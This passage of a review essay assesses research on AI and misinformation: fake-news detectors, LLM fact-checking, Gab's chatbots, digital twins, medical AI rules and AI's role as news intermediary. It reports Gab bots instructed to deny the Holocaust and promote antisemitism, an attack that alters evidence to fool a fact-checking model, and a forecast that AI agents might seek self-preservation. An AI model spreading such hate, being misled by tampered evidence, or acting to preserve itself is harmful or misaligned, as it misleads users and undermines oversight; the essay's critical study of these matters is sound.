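Fine-tuned classifiers still transfer poorly to new material. *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection* (Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 approaches on ten English datasets, including the one from the Macao paper. The best was DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. Its median F1 was 0.865 when the training and test articles came from the same dataset, but 0.535, not much better than guessing, when they came from different ones. Logistic regression, a far simpler method, fell from 0.765 to 0.52. It also scored 0.99 on the English dataset Sallami and colleagues used, so a high score there does not require a transformer.

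General-purpose language models did better on unfamiliar datasets. Dell'Oglio and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to label articles without giving it any examples, and its median F1 was 0.77 in both settings. The lack of decline was to be expected, since the model wasn't trained on one dataset and tested on another, but its score was well above DeBERTa's 0.535. It also beat MERMAID, a system designed to transfer between datasets, which scored 0.645 when trained on nine datasets and tested on the tenth.

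Some of this advantage may come from memorization. The datasets are public and several years old, so Qwen3-32B's original training data may have included the articles or reports debunking them. Testing on newer claims doesn't fully solve this problem. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims published after the models' training data ended and found that some concerned older events or policies that the data could already have covered.

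More capable models can also check a claim against evidence, which the classifiers in the Macao paper could not do. In *LiveFact* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received evidence contradicting 1,390 false claims and labelled 83% of them fake. It erred mainly by being too cautious, not by accepting the claims as true.

Accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 real-world claims. The model got 81% right with no evidence, 87% with ideal evidence and only 38% with evidence from a simple keyword-based search. The gain from ideal evidence was only four claims, but the loss from poor evidence is too large to be explained by the small sample. On a second set of 55 climate claims, poor evidence lowered accuracy only from 69% to 60%.

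A manipulator can also tamper with the evidence a model relies on. When Shah altered details in the most relevant sentences of the evidence but left the claims unchanged, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on English claims fell from 80% to as low as 17%.

AI-written news adds a further difficulty because it can be true. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) criticises studies that treat "machine-written" and "fake" as the same thing. A model that scores well on AI-written fake news may therefore be detecting machine writing rather than falsehood. This could apply to *MegaFake* (2024), in which DeBERTa was trained on AI-generated fake news and reached an F1 of 0.90 on an outside test set, which came from research on detecting machine-written text.

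Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, tested language models on 6,798 AI-written fake articles. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, caught 90–95% of the wholly invented stories but only 61–66% of those that slightly altered a true one. OpenAI's older GPT-4o caught less than 2% of the slightly altered stories, so progress has been rapid. But every article in the test was fake, so a model that called everything fake would have scored 100%. The results do not show how often Gemini 3 Flash would flag a true story, which matters to platforms that want to remove fake news without suppressing real reporting.

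## The four shorter papers: Gab, digital twins, medical AI and misinformation

The four shorter papers are a case study, a system design and two position papers, which argue for a view without reporting new data. None of the four contains proofs or controlled tests. They discuss the future more than the regular papers do, and there is now evidence on several of their predictions.

### Gab and its chatbots

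Florian Barbaro and Andy Skumanich wrote a case study of Gab, a lightly moderated social network that Andrew Torba founded in 2016 as an uncensored alternative to the large platforms. Gab's users tend to be openly white Christian nationalist, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *New report analyzes dynamics on alt-platform Gab*, and the network has links to the 2018 Pittsburgh synagogue shooting. The paper's title on dblp includes "Impending Use of GenAI to Promote Mal-Info", in effect a forecast that fringe networks like Gab would soon use generative AI to spread harmful content.

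This was a fairly safe prediction, because in January 2023, seven months before the workshop, Torba had published "Christians Must Enter the AI Arms Race", which argued that existing AI systems had a liberal and satanic worldview and that Christians should build their own. The Daily Dot reported that Gab also promised an alternative to ChatGPT when it launched its first bot, Gabby.

As it had promised, Gab introduced a set of chatbots in December 2023, each with a deliberate bias. Soon afterwards Gilbert, in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, counted 91 characters, including versions of Adolf Hitler and Donald Trump. Several questioned whether the Holocaust happened. The default character, Arya, was instructed to believe that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated and to oppose vaccines.

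The closest look at how these chatbots behave is *Modes of Analyzing Disinformation Narratives With AI/ML/Text Mining* (2024), a later paper by Skumanich and Han Kyul Kim of the University of Southern California. They collected 119 prompts that 36 Gab users sent to a bot named Conspiracy AI in the last 12 days of December 2023. The users asked about moon landings, government plots and a flat earth, and three of the five most prominent names in their prompts suggested antisemitism.

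The researchers then took 20 prompts that contained names such as "Jews" or "Adolf Hitler" and entered the same prompts into ChatGPT, which declined to give a relevant answer to 17. Conspiracy AI promoted the antisemitic or neo-Nazi ideas in 18 of the prompts, and debunked the idea or expressed mild concern in the other two. Skumanich and Kim mention no independent check of how they classified the answers, but the difference is large even for so small a sample. The data are less informative about demand, because they amount to about ten prompts a day and the program that collected them may have missed some.

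Skumanich and Kim define mal-info as genuine information manipulated to cause harm. But they also use the term for hate speech and conspiracy theories, many of them plainly false, so it covers much of what other authors call disinformation.

Their other paper, *Modes of Tracking Mal-Info in Social Media with AI/ML Tools*, also from 2024, is weaker evidence about Gab as a whole. They collected 788 posts from July 2019 to April 2023 that shared one hashtag, a slur for conservatives whom the far right considers traitors. Posts chosen for a slur are bound to be hostile, so they cannot show how common hostility is on Gab. The number of posts peaked in May and June 2022, around the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, and the calls for gun control that followed. The paper on Conspiracy AI has the same month-by-month list of distinctive words but describes the data behind it as a representative set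 of Gab posts, which is probably a mistake.

*Breaking Bad*, a 2025 study, tested how well language models detect misinformation made with Gab's tools. The researchers used Gab AI to write persuasive false posts about COVID-19. The models consistently failed to detect the posts when given no examples, but did significantly better with a few well-chosen ones. The researchers produced the posts themselves, so the study doesn't show how much of this material Gab's users publish.

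Gab AI now also answers users who tag it on X and has produced tens of thousands of replies there, according to *Gab AI* by Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism. Barbaro and Skumanich were right that Gab would adopt generative AI, and its chatbots do promote hateful ideas. There is still no good measure of whether the chatbots have changed anyone's views, or how much they have added to the hateful content people on Gab were already writing.

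### A design for a conversational digital twin

Gab's Hitler and Trump characters are crude relatives of the system in the workshop's first invited paper. Iqbal, Volonte and colleagues (2023), in *A GPT-based Practical Architecture for Conversational Human Digital Twins*, set out to build a virtual replica of a person that can hold a spoken conversation and show emotion. Their design divides the software into three parts:

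- Detectors take in the user's speech from a microphone, and facial expressions and other non-verbal cues from a camera.
- A response generator works out what the twin should say and with what tone and expression, using a model of its personality.
- Synthesizers turn the response into a voice and a matching facial animation.

A basic version needs only the speech component from each part. The user talks to an avatar in Unity3D, a game engine. A simple volume threshold marks where each utterance begins and ends, and Unity3D sends the recording to a server. The speech recognition program DeepSpeech converts it to text there, and a version of GPT-3 further trained on sample conversations writes a reply. The server sends back the reply as audio, with timed settings for the avatar's mouth that match its lips to the sounds.

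In this design, the server cannot start work until the user stops talking, so every reply is delayed. Converting speech to text also discards the speaker's tone of voice, and the basic version has no other way to detect emotion. The researchers wanted to use open-source tools, but neither GPT-3 nor Unity3D is open source.

A more basic problem is that the system may not be a twin of any real person. Iqbal and colleagues get the avatar's personality from conversations "in some pre-defined scenario". This could produce a convincing museum guide or patient, but replicating a particular person would require that person's own speech or writing, which the system doesn't use. The researchers report no evaluation, so there are no figures for the delay, how natural users found the avatar, or how closely it resembled anyone.

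OpenAI's gpt-realtime, released in August 2025, takes in and produces speech with a single model, whereas Iqbal and colleagues needed a chain of separate programs. Using one model shortens the delay and preserves more of the speaker's tone. A developer would still have to add the face and the particular person's character that distinguish a digital twin from an ordinary voice assistant.

In their last section, on ethics, Iqbal and colleagues warn that the technology has harmful as well as useful applications, that twins require large amounts of sensitive data, and that automated decisions can be biased or fail in unexpected ways. They want informed consent from users, control over how much data users share, and clear accountability. The architecture includes none of these safeguards, although they promise in the abstract to examine what it takes to create digital twins responsibly.

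Much of the section would apply equally to a digital twin of a factory, which engineers build from sensor data. The section does not discuss impersonation, the most obvious danger of a machine that talks like a real person. Gab's chatbot that speaks in Trump's name, for example, required neither his private data nor his consent, because public material was enough. Rules on collecting users' data would not have prevented it. A voice and an animated face would make such a copy more convincing, and possibly more useful for fraud.

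### Medical AI and the rules for it

Consent and accountability are also central to Larasati's *AI in Healthcare*, which covers a field that already has a good deal of law. Larasati identifies four risks and suggests a remedy for each.

| Risk | What can go wrong | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Incomplete or unrepresentative data lead to misdiagnosis or unequal treatment | More diverse training data |
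| Safety | Errors and malfunctions harm patients | Official standards, testing and continued monitoring |
| Interpretability | Doctors cannot tell how a system reached its conclusion | Systems that explain their recommendations |
| Privacy | Someone uses patient data without proper consent or protection | Ethics committees and regulators |

Larasati's medical example of bias is an algorithm that selected patients for extra care and favoured white patients over equally ill Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues explained in *Science* in 2019 that the algorithm predicted how much patients would cost and treated cost as a measure of need. Black patients had received less care for the same level of illness, so their lower costs made them look healthier than they were. More diverse data would not have solved this problem, because the developers had built the algorithm to predict cost instead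 of need.

Larasati then discusses the rules, which include the EU's Medical Device Regulation and data protection law (the GDPR), an action plan from the US Food and Drug Administration, and guidelines from the World Health Organization. Larasati reports that critics find them too general, with little specific guidance on matters such as how to make an algorithm explainable. Critics also call them "toothless", since no body is clearly responsible for enforcing them. Others fear that strict rules would discourage useful inventions. Larasati accepts that writing a rule for every medical use of AI would be very difficult, but still wants more specific requirements, from data collection through to the patient's right to refuse.

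Larasati's complaint about enforcement is fairer to the World Health Organization's guidelines, which are advice, than to the GDPR and the Medical Device Regulation, which are binding law. Authorities can enforce those laws by imposing fines or keeping a device off the market. Larasati doesn't separate the two kinds of rules clearly, so the criticism is rather general.

Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes outcome-based explanations from process-based ones. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasons for a particular decision, such as which part of a scan led the system to flag a possible tumour. A process-based explanation covers how people designed, tested and managed the system. The paper's sharpest point is that most explainable AI methods provide only outcome-based explanations. Larasati concludes that regulations should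 state exactly what an explanation has to include.

In the case of the biased care algorithm, an explanation of one patient's score might accurately list that patient's diagnoses and past treatment and reveal nothing wrong. An account of the process would have to mention the source of the problem, which was that the algorithm predicted cost. No software can extract such an account from a finished model alone. Developers and hospitals have to keep records and disclose them, so this kind of explanation is a suitable subject for regulation.

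The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were supposed to supply some of the detail that Larasati wanted. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Until then, medical AI in the EU remains subject mainly to the older laws that Larasati's critics found too vague.

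Evidence for the benefits of medical AI has improved faster than the rules governing it. Larasati cites a claim that IBM's Watson found treatment options that doctors had missed in 30% of 1,000 cancer cases. The source is a 2016 newspaper article about IBM's investment in Watson, and finding another option does not necessarily help the patient. Larasati also cites a study in which Google's system missed fewer breast cancers than the radiologists who had made the original diagnoses. That is better evidence, but it does not show what happens when doctors use such a system in a clinic.

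A Swedish trial has since tested this directly by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. In interim results, AI had also reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant, so the benefit to women's later health is less certain than the improvement in detection.

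The trial is reassuring mainly about safety. It shows that researchers can establish whether a system helps by measuring results, even if nobody can fully explain how it reads a scan. That weakens the case for requiring interpretability for every medical use. The trial leaves open whether such a system is biased, because one that works well for women in Sweden may do worse for groups underrepresented in its training data.

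### AI and the return of the intermediary

In the last paper, *The role of AI in the misinformation ecosystem*, Claros and Dalkir (2023) ask whether AI does more to spread misinformation or to contain it, and conclude that it will do both. They define misinformation, regardless of intent, as content that misrepresents what the evidence supports, usually judged by scientific consensus.

Claros and Dalkir sort the challenges by when they expect them. The immediate ones come from the language models themselves, which make things up, reproduce the racism and sexism in their training data, and write so fluently that people overestimate their intelligence. ChatGPT's warning that it may be inaccurate helps only users who take notice and have time to check. They also mention that the models could fail at simple maths. That example is badly out of date, but fluent errors are still a problem, and better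 models may give people less reason to check.

In the medium term, they expect a race between AI that produces disinformation and AI that detects it. They also worry about jobs becoming less secure and about the power of technology companies that own both the platforms and the moderation systems. In the long term, AI systems might become independent agents that try to preserve themselves, or might work with people to build shared knowledge.

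Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report in *Industrialized Deception* that detection has improved but that the competition between deception and detection continues. Participants in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety* (2026) said generative AI tools let people with few skills or resources do harm that once took more effort, and let attackers write in languages they do not speak.

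The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* argues that cheaper production of false content matters less if nobody sees it. Getting the content into people's feeds costs far more than creating it, and AI does not reduce that cost. Later data from X complicate the argument. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* examined 91,452 misleading posts from Community Notes, in which users add corrections to other people's posts. Posts with AI-generated content tended to come from smaller accounts and were slightly less believable, but they were more likely to go viral. The sample leaves out false posts that never received a note, which may include many AI-generated ones that hardly anyone saw.

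Claros and Dalkir divide the possible safeguards into two groups. One group, safety within a system, covers changes to the AI itself, such as training a detector on the attacks people use to fool it, which Sallami and colleagues also planned to try. Claros and Dalkir warn that such technical improvements can have values built into them without anyone noticing. A system that removes misinformation efficiently might still reinforce the inequalities that make conspiracy theories attractive.

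Safety across systems means coordinating law, education, technical standards and public databases of AI failures, with bans where necessary. Claros and Dalkir cite a proposal by Yoshua Bengio to ban AI that acts in the world and allow only AI that studies it. But developers have since released AI agents for many kinds of work, and the organisers of the workshop's fourth edition asked for papers on how to oversee these agents.

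The web let people bypass editors, librarians and other traditional intermediaries, but it also left them to judge every claim for themselves. Claros and Dalkir expect many to tire of this and return to trusted sources over the coming decade, a process they call re-intermediation. They leave open whether the new intermediaries will be human or artificial.

If people choose chatbots, the chatbots' owners could gain considerable influence. Claros and Dalkir warn that AI could then pass on misinformation to people who turned to it to avoid checking for themselves. AI can also be an "invisible" actor, as when a platform's moderation system removes posts that users never learn about.

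In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, 7% of respondents said they used chatbots for news each week, including 15% of those under 25. People who tag Gab AI on X are also asking a machine to interpret events for them, and their choice shows that people can trust an unreliable intermediary. Claros and Dalkir allow for either kind of intermediary, so a revival of newspapers and a mass move to chatbots would both count as confirmation. A better test would be whether people who use chatbots for news stop checking claims themselves, which figures on weekly use don't measure.
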